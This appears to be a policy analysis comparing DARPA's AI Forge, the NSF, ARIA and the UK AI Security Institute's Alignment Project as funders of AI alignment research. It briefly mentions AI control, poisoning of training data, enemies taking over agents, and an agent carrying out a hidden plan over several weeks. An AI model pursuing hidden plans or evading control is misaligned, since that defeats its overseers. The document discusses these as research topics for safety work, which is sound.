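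To test whether that pattern causes the label, the researchers suppress it, leave everything else alone, and run the same 200 photographs through the model again. If the label changes in 160 of them, the model was relying heavily on the sand, and the analyst can predict that it will probably miss army trucks parked on snow. If the label changes in only four, the sand probably mattered little. The researchers still can't be certain, because the model may have a second route to the same answer that takes over when they block the first.

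Researchers have already done experiments like this on language models. DARPA wants methods that work at the scale of real deployments and let operators predict how a model will behave under stress, including when its internal logic shifts during use. In the example, a good method would warn the analyst about snow before the model had seen any. Such a method could also help alignment researchers find out whether a model behaves well because it has learned what its developers intended, or for another reason that might not hold later.

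The AI control area covers ways to specify what people want an AI system to do, keep it within those limits and correct it when it goes wrong, so it includes a good deal of alignment research. Adversarial robustness includes protecting models from attackers who tamper with their training data. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, so it wants models that remain reliable even if some of the data is malicious. This area also includes groups of AI agents, which O'Brien had asked for, but its main concern there is an enemy taking over some of the agents.

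### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA's research plan describes the challenges as "underfunded and under-explored" but gives no figures for what companies spend on them. The claim is doubtful for the three areas as a whole, because leading AI companies have their own interpretability teams, pay people to attack their models, and study how to keep AI agents under control. They have commercial reasons to do this work, since banks, like armies, don't want agents that strangers can manipulate.

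The claim is more convincing for some of the specific problems. Few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of classified information without leaking between them, or one that keeps working while an enemy jams its communications. A company might also underinvest in shared tests of robustness, because it would pay for them while its competitors got most of the benefit. Public money and open licences are a sensible answer to that problem.

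The eight companies at the January workshop were well placed to say which problems they were neglecting, but they also had an interest in the government paying for work they would otherwise have to fund themselves. DARPA openly offers AI companies a chance to use top university researchers and to "expand national security credibility". DARPA's case would be stronger if it published even a rough estimate of existing spending on each challenge.

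Marge's argument about combining resources doesn't depend on whether companies neglect the work. Academics can study questions that would embarrass a company or take too long to benefit it, and AI Forge could give them models and computing power they would not otherwise have. AI Forge's value will depend largely on how much access the companies provide. The first cycle offered cloud access but not copies of models for universities to run themselves. An experiment like the one on aerial photographs requires access to a model's internal workings, which an ordinary cloud service for a commercial model doesn't provide.

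### What a national-security purpose leaves out

Eleven of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists for AI Forge are military or intelligence bodies, and the two civilian ones are the NSF and the US institute. Military sponsorship makes some kinds of safety research easier to fund. Armed forces expect intelligent enemies and need to know how a system will behave in untested situations, so they have good reason to pay for demanding work on robustness and interpretability. Much of that work would also be useful to civilians.

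The purpose also affects which questions researchers can ask. One first-cycle challenge concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. This lets a system adapt quickly, but it also gives an enemy a way to corrupt it gradually. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make continual learning secure. A proposal to study whether the military should use such systems at all would not fit the challenge.

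AI Forge puts little emphasis on AI's effects on the rest of society. By contrast, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, devotes one of its main parts to "societal resilience", which includes monitoring how AI is developing and spreading, responding to incidents, and building institutions for a world with many AI agents. None of AI Forge's 15 original challenges is mainly about these subjects. The NSF's earlier programme did not cover them either, but it did invite work on civilian uses such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. A researcher who wants to make a hospital's AI system safer may be able to use AI Forge's results, but would find it hard to get AI Forge funding.

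## Should research agencies or the institutes fund alignment work?

Officials and researchers have rarely debated in public which government bodies should pay for alignment research. Their reasons appear mostly in funding decisions, a letter from members of Congress and an online argument from 2022. The cases for research agencies and for joint funding are therefore partly reconstructed.

### The case for research agencies

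The Biden administration originally wanted the US institute to fund outside research as well as test models. In December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the institute would award the money. They warned that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked criticism from subject-matter experts, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They asked NIST to hold grant recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. They also wanted it to avoid paying for invalid tests or for research that companies kept secret, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*.

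A research agency can meet these demands more easily than a new institute. The NSF already has reviewers, rules on conflicts of interest and decades of experience rejecting weak proposals.

Keeping testing and grant-making apart would also reduce conflicts of interest. An institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, so it needs their goodwill. If a professor asked it for £500,000 to show that a leading company's method of supervising its models doesn't work, the institute might worry that the company would respond by restricting its access. An NSF programme officer wouldn't have this worry, because the NSF has no such access.

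The members of Congress did not go that far. Two months later, three of the six asked for another $10 million for the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office. Their concern was evidently how the institute would choose projects.

The clearest official preference for an agency is the Trump administration's decision that DARPA should lead AI Forge, with the institute as a collaborator. The institute's small budget may have been a reason. In May 2024 NIST was spending only $6 million on it, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. Four AI Forge projects at the first cycle's maximum would have used all of that.

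### The case for the institutes

Alignment is a young field, and a reviewer may need specialist knowledge to tell whether an idea is new or just an old one described in new terms. AISI employs alignment researchers who can judge this and then help with the research it funds. Its Alignment Project is the best evidence of what an institute can do as a funder.

AISI launched its alignment research fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and made 60 awards. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The same release says the winners came from eight countries.

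Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, and could discuss ideas with an AISI expert throughout the project.

The awards cover an unusual range of subjects. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

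Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying the incentives and information that shape an AI system's behaviour. One of their questions is what a system should remember. An agent that forgets every conversation would find it harder to carry out a hidden plan over several weeks, but it also couldn't learn from past mistakes. Review panels in computer science and economics might each have decided that the proposal belonged to the other field.

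### The case for joint funding

In the UK, research agencies and the AI Security Institute (AISI) already support alignment work together. ARIA and UKRI are among the Alignment Project's 16 backers, and both gave their reasons in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Ammann, then Technical Specialist for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, hoped to work with AISI on mathematically rigorous assurances that would complement the programme. Charlotte Deane, who heads UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, wanted to connect basic science with the practical problems of alignment.

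These statements suggest a sensible division of labour. The institute knows which alignment problems matter, and the agencies know how to run grants and which mathematicians or engineers might help. Each can also bring money the other could not raise.

In the US, the agencies are in charge. DARPA describes the institute as a close collaborator on AI Forge. A letter launching the programme's latest phase, reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, even put the institute's initials in its name. It is unclear how much influence the institute has over individual awards.

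Even with joint funding, one body usually runs the fund. If that body loses interest or staff, its partners' contributions may stop reaching researchers too.

### The case against government money

Some people in the field doubted that the government should pay for this research at all. In early 2022 the NSF asked the public to suggest topics for its Convergence Accelerator, which picks a few subjects each year. *Action* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a coordinated campaign to make AI safety one of them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who had proposed the idea, said a similar campaign had led the NSF to choose disinformation and spend $9 million on it.

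Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that NSF involvement was "likely net-negative for the world". In what Habryka called a very rough outline, the main reasons were:

- private donors already had more money than good researchers could use, so the NSF would add little;
- people at several organisations had told Habryka that they regretted taking government money because it distorted their research;
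- government funding had derailed other fields, such as nanotechnology, by changing what researchers had an incentive to study;
- official attention would attract hostile people, and might encourage a race to build powerful AI by making it more prestigious.

Another commenter feared that the NSF would choose reviewers with impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem, and that academics in nearby fields would then describe their existing work as "safety" and take most of the money.

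Supporters of the campaign replied that the surplus of private money might not last, and that more good research would justify some wasted grants. One suggested asking the NSF to fund only interpretability, where it would be harder to drift off the subject. In the LessWrong discussion of *Action*, others argued that NSF grants would make the field look legitimate and attract many more talented people. A sceptic there worried that academics might entrench a mistaken way of thinking about alignment before anyone had found a better one, and put the chance of something like this at 6% or more.

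Habryka's evidence on distortion is hard to assess because it comes from private conversations with unnamed people. The argument about money is easier to check. The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, collapsed in November 2022, much sooner than Habryka had expected funding to change. The Alignment Project had 800 applicants in 2025, which shows that many researchers wanted money but not how many deserved it.

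In July 2026 the private funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment non-profit, after six weeks of discussions, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, although $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution also reports a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new teams, which supports Habryka's view that money isn't the only constraint. But a large grant to one organisation does little for a university mathematician whom Coefficient Giving doesn't know about.

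### How the programmes compare

| | Who chooses | Size of grant | Model access | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (Safeguarded AI) | Programme director | £2.5–3.5m planned for each cybersecurity Blue Team | Teams can use commercial models | Eight cybersecurity projects chosen, call still open |
| NSF (Safe Learning-Enabled Systems) | NSF officials, advised by outside reviewers | Up to $800,000 or $1.5m | Applicants arrange their own | Closed after two planned rounds |
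| AI Forge | Governing Council | Up to $1.5m in the first cycle | Cloud computing and model credits | No projects announced by late November |
| AISI (Alignment Project) | AISI shortlists, then expert reviewers and a moderation board | £50,000–£1m | Cloud computing and model credits | 60 grants made, no similar round expected in 2026 |

### Who can recognise good alignment research

The NSF's record partly supports the fear about reviewers, since few of its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards went to work close to alignment. But the rules favoured robots and vehicles, so the reviewers may have picked the best of what they received.

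Funding decisions depended heavily on AISI's own judgement. According to its figures, it turned away about seven in eight applicants before the outside experts assessed full proposals, and about three in five of the remaining applicants won a grant. An idea that AISI's staff considered misguided would probably never have reached an outside reviewer.

The House members' complaint about a self-referential field matters most here, because alignment specialists are few and often know one another. Bengio, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and also founded LawZero, which won a grant. There is no sign that Bengio influenced the award, and AISI says other reviewers did the assessments, but the process would be easier to trust if AISI published how it handles such conflicts.

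A fair test would be to give the same 100 proposals to an academic panel and to AISI's staff, and fund some that only one group liked. After five years, assessors who didn't know which group had chosen each project could compare the results. A cheaper first step would be to ask an academic panel to rescore a sample of the applications AISI has rejected. If the two groups largely agreed, it would matter much less which group controlled the money.

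### Whether a funder needs access to models

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, used to think most safety research belonged inside AI companies because they had the best access to models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this "a bad take". Some work is easier to do inside a company, such as large-scale training experiments or studies of the internal workings of the newest models. But Irving now thinks companies pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, and that independent researchers might find ones that work.

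The Alignment Project's awards support this. Bergemann and Morris can develop much of their theory without using an AI model, and Silverstein and Ganguli mainly need computing power to train their own models.

Access to unreleased models can still help a funder choose better projects. Suppose an applicant wants to spend two years fixing a fault that AISI's testers have already seen disappear from those models. AISI could fund something else, while the NSF, which wouldn't know this, would probably fund the project. Confidentiality might prevent AISI from telling the applicant why it turned the project down.

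Access could also become scarcer. Resolution expects companies to withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods and share them only with organisations that have strong security. Governments might also restrict sharing. An institute that companies already trust could then arrange access for researchers. The Alignment Project's credits and AI Forge's cloud service don't necessarily include access to these models.

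Funders could measure how much this matters by asking grant holders which experiments they abandoned for lack of access. If only five of the Alignment Project's 60 teams named an important experiment, agencies would lose little by having no special relationship with developers. If 30 did, the institutes would have a strong advantage.

### Independence from companies and ministers

AISI has close ties to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist, sits on the project's advisory board, and AISI has a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind.

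AISI's ties to ministers have strengthened in recent months. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter he had received about the growing risks, and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

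Irving valued AISI partly because its closeness to government meant its research could affect decisions unusually directly. But a government that has taken a public position on AI may be less willing to fund research that undermines that position. Resolution's founders said they stayed outside AI companies because "We might need to yell", and researchers who depend on ministers might also need to criticise them publicly.

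Some agencies are more independent than others. ARIA has the best legal protection from ministers. NSF grants now require review by a political appointee or a delegate, and DARPA drew up AI Forge's first challenges after consulting eight AI companies. Moving alignment grants from AISI to DARPA would therefore replace one set of pressures with another.

No published evidence shows that a company or minister has blocked an Alignment Project grant. The worry about corporate influence would look much weaker if, over the next two years, researchers funded by the project published several papers exposing serious flaws in its corporate backers' models and those companies kept contributing. Records of which proposals AISI rejected, and why, would be even better evidence.

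### Whether agencies stay with alignment

General research agencies can easily shift funding away from alignment because they have many other good uses for the money. ARIA had sensible reasons for turning Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity, but a researcher who had planned a career around the original programme would still have to look elsewhere for funding.

AI Forge may be moving in the opposite direction, toward alignment. According to GovSignals, its second-cycle challenges include verifying that people can still steer an AI system as its objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research and development autonomously. Both are closer to alignment than protecting a model from an enemy's tampering is.

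An institute's priorities can also shift. AISI has put more emphasis on security since 2025, and its alignment team lost several senior members this year. In October, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* still listed one alignment vacancy, to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, but the job seems closer to control than to the theoretical work that the departing researchers wanted to pursue.

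To compare the funders properly, someone would need to classify all their grants by one definition of alignment and track alignment's share of the money over several years. The definition would affect the result, since counting control as alignment, as AISI's fund does, would make AI Forge look much more like an alignment programme.

### Whether the money lasts

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government promised that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had announced on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

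AISI gave no reason for the delay in its notice. The most obvious explanation is that the people who ran the fund had left. In June, Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team helped found Resolution. They included Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. Irving gave family reasons for leaving AISI and moving to California. The timing doesn't prove that these departures delayed the second round, but a specialised fund is vulnerable when a few specialists can leave together.

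A shortage of money is a less likely explanation. In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the £66 million AISI reports having each year. But the announcement described AISI as a tester of powerful models and earmarked none of the money for alignment grants.

AISI's earlier schemes were also short. It announced grants for research on wider social systems in 2024, the Challenge Fund in March 2025, and the Alignment Project four months later. An academic who relies on a series of short schemes can't easily promise a doctoral student four years of work.

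The agencies have not clearly done better, since the NSF's programme has closed and ARIA's ends in 2027. AI Forge plans a new call about every six months and lets rejected universities reapply with revised ideas, according to GovSignals, but each award lasts only a year. DARPA (2026) hopes that AI companies will eventually invest in the same research. That could keep the work going longer, but the companies would again choose the projects.

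The most useful evidence will come in 2027. If AISI uses some of its new money to open another alignment round, the missed summer round will look like a delay caused by staff changes. If it doesn't, and AI Forge makes its first awards and keeps to its six-month schedule, the agencies will look like the more dependable funders. A longer-term test is how many of the Alignment Project's 60 teams are still working on alignment two years after their grants end.
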